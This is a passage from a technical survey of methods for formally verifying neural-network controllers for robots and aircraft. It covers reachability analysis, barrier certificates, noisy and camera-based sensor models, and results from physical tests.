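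| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

One forward run can establish both properties, so a fair comparison uses the sum of FaBRIC's two running times. By that measure, FaBRIC was about twice as fast as the forward run for the car, and nearly four times as fast with the largest network. It took almost twice as long for the attitude controller and more than seven times as long for TORA. The attitude proof covers only ten steps of 0.1 seconds each, so each approach needed over an hour and a half of computation to verify one second of flight.

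### Hybrid zonotopes for controllers with memory

The LiDAR robot's network can't determine the robot's speed. A recurrent network, which stores numbers from one step to the next, could estimate the speed by comparing successive images. The cell method would have to treat these numbers as extra state coordinates. Eight such coordinates, each divided into eight intervals, would multiply the number of cells by about 17 million.

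*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) avoids this by assuming that the memory starts at zero, so that the starting state determines everything that follows. It represents sets of states as hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope is the set of points that an affine formula produces when its variables satisfy given linear equations. Some of the variables can take any value between −1 and 1, and the others must be exactly −1 or 1. Each choice of the two-valued variables gives one convex piece, so a single formula can describe a set with many pieces.

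Zhang and Xu avoid inverting the network by computing the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state at a later time t. They get the forward reachable set by keeping only the pairs whose first state lies in the starting set, and the backprojection set by keeping only those whose second state lies in an obstacle. Both sets are exact for ReLU networks.

Every neuron that might change phase adds a binary variable at each time step, so the description soon becomes hard to use. Zhang and Xu therefore limit the number of these variables. If a neuron's input ranges from α < 0 to β > 0, the usual approximation encloses its bent graph in a triangle of area −αβ/2. They represent the neurons with the largest triangles exactly and approximate the rest. Raising the limit never enlarges the computed set, and a high enough limit makes it exact.

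Their main example has two connected carts with four state coordinates and a controller with eight memory units. By the fifth time step, only nine phases were uncertain, so computing the exact sets was feasible. They worked backward from a small unsafe region to find all the starting states that lead into it at that step, and the trajectories in between. They report no computation times. A trained network also modeled the carts' motion, so the result applies to the real carts only as far as that network describes them accurately.

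Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward analysis for safety proofs because the starting set is usually much smaller than the whole state space that the backward calculation has to cover. If the proof fails, the backward set shows which starting states are responsible.

### Rounding the state: ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran analyze ACAS Xu by rounding five quantities before the network receives them: the two coordinates of the relative position, the own aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. They don't round the aircraft's motion. Each combination of rounded values gives the network one input, so they can run the network on that input and record its advisory instead of reasoning about its neurons. This works for any type or size of network, and graphics processors can run many inputs at once.

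The search starts from all states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude. Bak and Tran divide these into small eight-dimensional polytopes (convex sets with flat sides) that contain the positions and velocities of both aircraft. For each polytope they assume one of the five possible advisories and proceed as follows:

1. Calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. For a known turn rate the motion is linear, so this step is exact.
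2. List the rounded states that overlap this earlier set.
3. Run the network on each one, and keep those for which it gives the assumed advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain, until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts to operate.

Step 3 covers five possible networks, because the system chooses its network according to the advisory before that one.

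If no path leads back to the edge of the operating range, the system with rounding is safe. If one does, the collision might exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran then search again with finer rounding until they find a starting state from which the original networks, without rounding, also steer the aircraft into a collision. They found the unsafe trajectories described at the start this way, and a simulation reproduces each one, which proves that the collision occurs within the model.

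A proof of safety is harder to transfer. Bak and Tran proved the system safe for a restricted range of own-aircraft speeds, but only when the network's inputs were rounded. The proof would apply to an aircraft that rounded its inputs in the same way before running the network. A LiDAR robot couldn't easily do this, because it receives laser readings and would first have to work out its position from them.

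### Forward sets and barrier certificates

Akinwande and colleagues divide forward reachability methods into two groups. Propagation methods push a simple shape through the motion and the network in turn, and can handle more dimensions. Combinatorial methods put both into one solver query, which is more precise but takes longer. Ivanov and colleagues showed for the racing car that forward analysis also works with LiDAR.

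Forward methods usually stop after a fixed number of steps, but if a later set lies inside an earlier one, the guarantee has no time limit. In the corridor, for example, positions from 1 to 4 lead to positions from 2 to 3.5, which lie inside the first range.

A barrier certificate provides such a guarantee without computing any sequence of sets. The function must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every collision, and it must never go from zero or below to a positive value in one step. For the drone axis on which drag exactly cancels the growing swings, one such function is

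p² + 0.1pv + v² − 0.99

Its value stays constant during the motion and is positive wherever the drone touches a wall at −1 or 1. Every state where the value is zero or negative is therefore safe forever, but no finite set of straight-sided cells could certify any part of this region.

The function is hard to find. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training a second network to serve as the certificate. Sampled states guide the training, and a solver then checks whether the conditions hold everywhere. Failing to find a certificate does not show whether the robot is safe.

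### Comparison with the cell method

| Method | Time horizon | Termination | State dimension | Sensor model | Can it prove a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Unlimited | Always | Any in principle, but cells grow exponentially; no complete run | LiDAR among known polygons | No, but simulation can confirm one |
| Linear programs (BReach-LP) | Fixed, or unlimited if a set is empty | Always | 2 in tests | None; the network receives the state | No |
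| FaBRIC | Fixed; 10 to 50 steps in tests | Always, with solver time limits | 4 and 6 in tests | None; the network receives the state | Only with an under-approximation from the obstacle |
| Hybrid zonotopes | Fixed; 5 steps in the main test | Always, but possibly after exponential time | 4 in the main test | None; the network receives the state | Yes, if the sets are exact |
| Quantized backreachability | Unlimited | Not guaranteed, but no endless path appeared in practice | 8, with 5 rounded quantities | Perfect measurements of both aircraft | Yes, by simulation without rounding |
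| Forward reachability | Usually fixed | Always for a fixed horizon | 4 and 6 in the FaBRIC tests | Usually none; LiDAR for the racing car | Only if a whole set lands in the obstacle |
| Barrier certificates | Unlimited | The search may never succeed | Limited by the search for a function | Must be part of the closed-loop model | No |

The LiDAR sensor is the main obstacle to using the newer backward methods on this robot. The imaging-adapted regions could help, since one could compute separate bounds for each region that the backreachable set overlaps.

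In the room with 142,487 regions, about 300 lie within one step of a small target, so computing the first step back would take about 2,400 linear programs. Once the box had grown to 2 metres on each side, it would overlap about 18,000 regions, and each step would take over 140,000 programs. That is still far fewer than the 43 million checks between nearby cells. The linear programs also treat velocity as continuous, so there are no velocity intervals to multiply the count.

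## Sensor noise, cameras and physical robots

In the original method, the scanner returns the same readings every time the robot is at a given position. Real scanners are less consistent, and no simple formula predicts what a camera records. Proofs are still possible with weaker sensor models, but these proofs guarantee less or depend on further assumptions.

### Random errors in the motion

Errors with a known limit only add arrows to the graph. A Gaussian error has no limit, so every cell would have an arrow to every other cell, including cells that contain walls, and the backward search would reject the whole workspace. For a useful answer, the graph has to record how likely each move is.

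*Formal Verification of Stochastic ReLU Neural Network Control System* (Sun, 2020) extends the cell method in this way. Its author is Shiqi Sun of Duke University, not Xiaowu Sun, who co-wrote the original paper. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents the same approach with a faster search.

In both versions, the noise affects only the motion, and the LiDAR readings remain exact. Noise in the readings would be harder to include because it would pass through the network's ReLUs and generally wouldn't stay Gaussian.

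Each arrow from one cell to another is labeled with an upper bound on the probability of that move from any state in the first cell. To test a candidate bound q, SMC looks for a state in the first cell whose average successor is positioned so that, for each side of the target cell considered separately, the noisy successor lands on the inner side with probability at least q. A successor in the target cell must be on the inner side of every boundary, so if SMC finds no such state, the probability of the move is below q. The thesis raises q in small steps until SMC finds no such state. The 2021 version uses binary search, which needs seven queries instead of up to 100 for a precision of 0.01.

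Suppose the robot in the eight-cell corridor has noise with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. From cell 4, its average next position is between 3 and 3.5. The upper bounds on the probabilities are 50 per cent for moving to cell 3, 97.7 per cent for staying in cell 4, and 2.3 per cent for moving to cell 5. They add up to 150 per cent because each assumes a different worst starting position.

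Let P̂(s, s') be the bound for the move from s to s', and let Pₖ(s) be a bound on the probability that a robot starting in s is in a collision k steps later. P₀ is 1 for cells that contain a collision state and 0 for all others. Each further step uses the one before:

Pₖ₊₁(s) = sum over all cells s' of P̂(s, s') × Pₖ(s')

If Pₖ were 10 per cent for cells 3, 4 and 5, this sum would give 15 per cent for cell 4, although the true probability could be at most about 10 per cent. To avoid this, Shiqi Sun adds up the successors starting with the most dangerous and stops when their probabilities total 100 per cent. Sun also merges targets that are far apart, since no single state can have a high probability of reaching both. For example, two targets with bounds of 90 per cent each might get a joint bound of 95 per cent instead of 180 per cent.

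The original method certifies that a robot never collides, whereas this one bounds the probability of a collision at a single step. The thesis abstract describes safety over the whole horizon, but the formal definition covers only step k. A robot that is inside an obstacle at step 2 and past it at step 3 would count as safe at step 3. Setting Pₖ to 1 for collision cells in every round would extend the guarantee to the whole horizon. The sum must also include a state for everything outside the modelled space, because Gaussian noise can push the robot there.

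No method could guarantee safety indefinitely here, because every step carries some risk. If a robot takes ten steps per second and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the robot has about a 58 per cent chance of colliding within a day.

Sun tested the method on a simulated point robot with a LiDAR scanner and a network of 32 neurons in three layers. For horizons of three, six and nine steps, the method gave tighter bounds than an earlier method on the same coarse division. In one cell, he also estimated the true probability from many simulated runs. The estimate stayed below the bounds, but the gap grew with the horizon.

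### A racing car in a hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov and colleagues tested both verification and physical driving with a small racing car. The car drives through a hallway with right-angled turns at up to about 2.4 metres per second. A network receives LiDAR distances and controls only the steering. The scanner turns with the car, so the affine sensor formula doesn't apply.

They used Verisig, a forward reachability tool for networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The car starts within a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway, and they had to prove that it stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. Verisig analysed the starting range in half-centimetre pieces, or smaller ones if that failed.

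| Beams | Neurons in each of two layers | Networks | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 64 | 6 | 5 verified |
| 21 | 128 | 6 | 5 verified |
| 41 | 64 | 1 | 98 of 100 pieces finished |
| 41 | 128 | 1 | Not verified |
| 61 | 64 or 128 | 2 | Not verified |

The full scanner has 1,081 beams, but even the 41-beam result was incomplete, because two pieces were still running when the researchers stopped them after 24 hours. Each piece took over three hours on average, so 100 pieces needed about two weeks of processor time. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the time in these tests. Most of the rest went into handling the car's motion and the different walls each beam could hit.

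They then drove the car ten times with each of the twelve 21-beam networks, first with most of the reflective surfaces in the hallway covered and then with them uncovered. These are the results grouped by how hard each network was to verify:

| Verification | Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with pieces of 0.5 cm | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
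| Needed pieces of 0.2 cm | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Failed | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

When the surfaces were covered, the networks that Ivanov and colleagues had verified drove safely in 90 per cent of runs, and the two they couldn't verify did so in 95 per cent. The researchers conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe driving in these runs, but the results are better evidence that the model is accurate than that a proof can tell good networks from bad ones.

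With the surfaces uncovered, the seven networks that were easiest to verify did best. Their training may explain this, since six of them came from the same learning algorithm and the seventh crashed in eight of its ten runs. One verified network crashed in all ten of its runs.

The proofs failed to carry over to the physical car mainly because of missing laser returns. When a beam reflects off a shiny surface and doesn't come back, the scanner reports no obstacle in that direction. With the car standing still, over 90 per cent of the other readings were within 5 centimetres of the model's predictions. A missing return can make a reading wrong by several metres, which a proof that allows for 5 centimetres of noise would not cover.

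The problem also appeared in simulation, where four networks drove safely in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of runs with five beams randomly missing near the turn. In the uncovered hallway, the same networks had driven safely in zero, four, nine and nine of their ten runs. Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network that tolerated these faults.

The cell method could represent a missing return as a choice between the true distance and the maximum distance. SMC could search these choices along with the ReLU phases, although there are over 20,000 ways to lose five of 21 beams. But the method could prove safety only for a network that tolerates the faults, and these experiments suggest that such networks are hard to train.

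### A learned sensor model for cameras

A camera image depends on lighting, surface markings and much else besides the robot's position, so there is no formula for computing the image from the robot's state. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) use a second neural network instead. This network, the generator, learns from example images to produce a plausible image for a given state.

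One test of the idea used a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, guided by a camera on its wing. The state consists of the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading error. The generator takes the state and two latent variables, which represent differences in the image that the state doesn't determine, such as whether a centre-line dash is visible. It outputs a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, which goes straight into the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and ordinary verification tools can analyse it.

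The remaining steps resemble the cell method. Katz and colleagues divide the state space into 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, they calculate the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could output for any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables. From these they compute a box that contains all possible next states, then draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that the box overlaps. This requires solving two optimisation problems per cell, or 32,768 in total, while checking every pair of cells would take 268 million queries.

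A backward search from the cells beyond the runway's edges then identifies the safe cells. The aircraft provably stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. The analysis is inconclusive for cells near an edge where the aircraft points away from the centre. A forward analysis also shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches an area near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

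Both results apply only to images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how well these represent the 10,000 training images by using a solver to find the generated image closest to each one. This revealed a faulty generator that had learned to leave out the centre-line dashes, so a proof based on it would have provided little evidence about a runway that has them.

The better generator's images matched the training images closely but not exactly, so a controller might respond differently to them. Katz and colleagues also restricted the latent variables to values between −0.8 and 0.8 after finding unrealistic images near the ends of the original range, −1 to 1, in their first verification results. They report that this barely changed how closely the generated images matched the training images, but it reduced the set of images that the proof covers. All the training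 images came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200-metre stretch of runway.

### Covering the real images

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, explicitly assume that every real image is within a distance ε of some image that the generator can produce for the same state. Under this assumption, if the verifier allows for an error of ε around every generated image, its proof also covers the real images.

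A single photograph could refute this assumption, but no finite set can confirm it, because the next one might be further away than ε. Ma and colleagues give no measured value of ε for their experiments.

They also replace complete coverage of the starting states with a sample. For each of N randomly chosen starting states, the verifier tries to prove safety for K steps under all values of the latent variables. If it succeeds for a share v of them, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new random start is safe is at least

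v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula subtracts about 3 percentage points, so if all 2,000 proofs succeeded, at least 97 per cent of random starts would be safe. They call the guarantee semi-probabilistic because it is statistical over starting states but covers the worst image at every step. An operator can't use it to check whether a particular new starting state is safe, as they could with a set of safe cells. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's starting states come from the same distribution as the sample.

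Ma and colleagues train the controller to make these proofs easier, by penalising wide bounds on its future positions and training more on difficult starts. This gave better guarantees than three earlier training methods in a flight simulator, a driving simulator and a miniature city with a physical F1Tenth car. They adapted the generator to the physical car's camera using 400 photographs and estimated the car's state in each by hand, so the guarantee for this car also relies on those estimates. They don't report how many times the physical car drove, so its results are hard to compare with those of the racing car.

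In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) avoid learned image generators because these may leave out images that really occur. They divide the scene into objects and describe how each one moves in the image as the state changes. In Acrobot, a standard simulated task with two linked arms, the first arm rotates about a fixed point and the second rotates about the moving end of the first.

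For a given range of joint angles, they bound each pixel between two affine functions of the movement. These bounds play the same role as the affine LiDAR formula, but they give upper and lower limits instead of an exact value. They then combine the objects' bounds, accounting for which objects cover others, and pass the result through the controller and the equations of motion. This gives a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach in the model.

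The guarantee no longer depends on how well a generator was trained, but the picture must consist of known objects that move exactly as described. The three simulated tasks that Estornell and colleagues used (Acrobot, a pendulum, and a cart with a pole) meet this condition. A camera in a real building also records shadows, reflections and unfamiliar objects, and someone would have to model all of these.

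### Verifying only a small safety module

Recent robot controllers often contain foundation models, which are networks trained on broad collections of text or images. These models are far too large for current verifiers. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a design called FEARL that leaves the foundation model unverified. A large controller condenses the camera image and a written instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module with two layers of 32 neurons uses this list and 11 LiDAR distances to choose whether the robot turns left, turns right or moves forward.

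The verification covers every possible list of numbers, so the result holds even if the large controller processes the image or the instruction incorrectly. It checks five rules about single actions, for instance that the robot must not move forward when the three middle beams all read at most 20 centimetres, but it doesn't track the robot's motion.

Nobody has proved that obeying these rules prevents collisions. As printed, each rule applies only if all its beams are short. The beams are 18 degrees apart, or about 6 centimetres at a distance of 20 centimetres, so a thin table leg might shorten only one beam and trigger no rule.

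The check is also statistical. A tool called ε-ProVe divides the module's possible inputs into a certified part and the rest. In most of the simulated tests, the target was 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified part, by volume, breaks a rule. If the robot often encounters those rule-breaking inputs, it could break rules more than 0.5 per cent of the time.

Outside the certified part, a runtime shield checks each action and replaces any that breaks a rule. The table shows the simulated results for indoor navigation with two different large controllers:

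| Large controller | Certified inputs | Success without → with shield | Violations without → with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| SmolVLA, an existing robot model | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |

With SmolVLA, replacing about one action in 90 reduced the success rate by 12 percentage points. The shield can therefore have a significant effect on the task even when the certified share is large.

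Corsi and colleagues then transferred a version of the system, without retraining it, to a physical Stretch 2 robot in an arena of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. They had certified 77.1 per cent of this version's inputs, at a lower confidence of 97.6 per cent. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of 18 runs and never collided. Without the shield, it had the same success rate but collided in five of 18 runs (27.8 per cent).

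If the shield had no effect, all five collisions would occur in the unshielded runs only about 2 per cent of the time. The shield probably helped, but 18 shielded runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15 per cent. The shield intervened in 7.8 per cent of steps, far more often than in the simulated indoor tasks.

The physical scanner measures 1,080 distances, which the software reduces to 11 by averaging neighbouring beams and the last three to five scans. If a beam has no valid reading left, the software uses the maximum distance of 3 metres. A reflective wall can then register as open space, as happened with the racing car. The verification can't detect this error because 3 metres is a normal input. Using zero instead would be safer, although the robot might then often stay still.

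Averaging also delays the readings. The average of five scans taken at ten per second is about 0.2 seconds old. At the simulated robot's top speed of 25 centimetres per second, this makes a wall ahead appear about 5 centimetres further away than it is, which matters when the rules apply only below 20 centimetres.

### Verifying while the robot drives

All these proofs are computed before the robot starts, but new obstacles may appear later. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *Case Study*, repeat a short reachability calculation while the robot is moving. They tested this only in simulation, on a small wheeled robot called a Turtlebot.

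The Turtlebot uses LiDAR and a map to estimate its position and heading, and the network receives only this estimate. The network learned to make a left turn from 100 demonstrations without obstacles, so it cannot avoid the random obstacles the researchers added. Every 0.2 seconds, the tool POLAR-Express computes a set that contains all the positions the robot could reach over the next ten steps. If this set overlaps an obstacle the LiDAR has detected, a backup controller takes over and steers the robot around it. The network regains control once its predicted path is clear.

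Looking further ahead gives earlier warnings, but the calculation takes longer and its errors accumulate. When Yang and colleagues increased the look-ahead from 10 to 30 steps, the share of time under the backup controller rose from 27 to 32 per cent. In their tests, only the less precise settings of POLAR-Express finished within 0.2 seconds on a laptop. The cell method would need only a quick lookup while the robot is running, but its safe set applies to a fixed map and would have to be recomputed for each new obstacle.

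The simulated robot avoided single and multiple obstacles, but POLAR-Express proves only that the network is safe for the next few steps if the position estimate is accurate and the robot has detected every obstacle nearby. Safety after a switch depends on the backup controller, which Yang and colleagues assume is safe without verifying it. They also note that the backup controller could bring the robot into states from which the network cannot recover.
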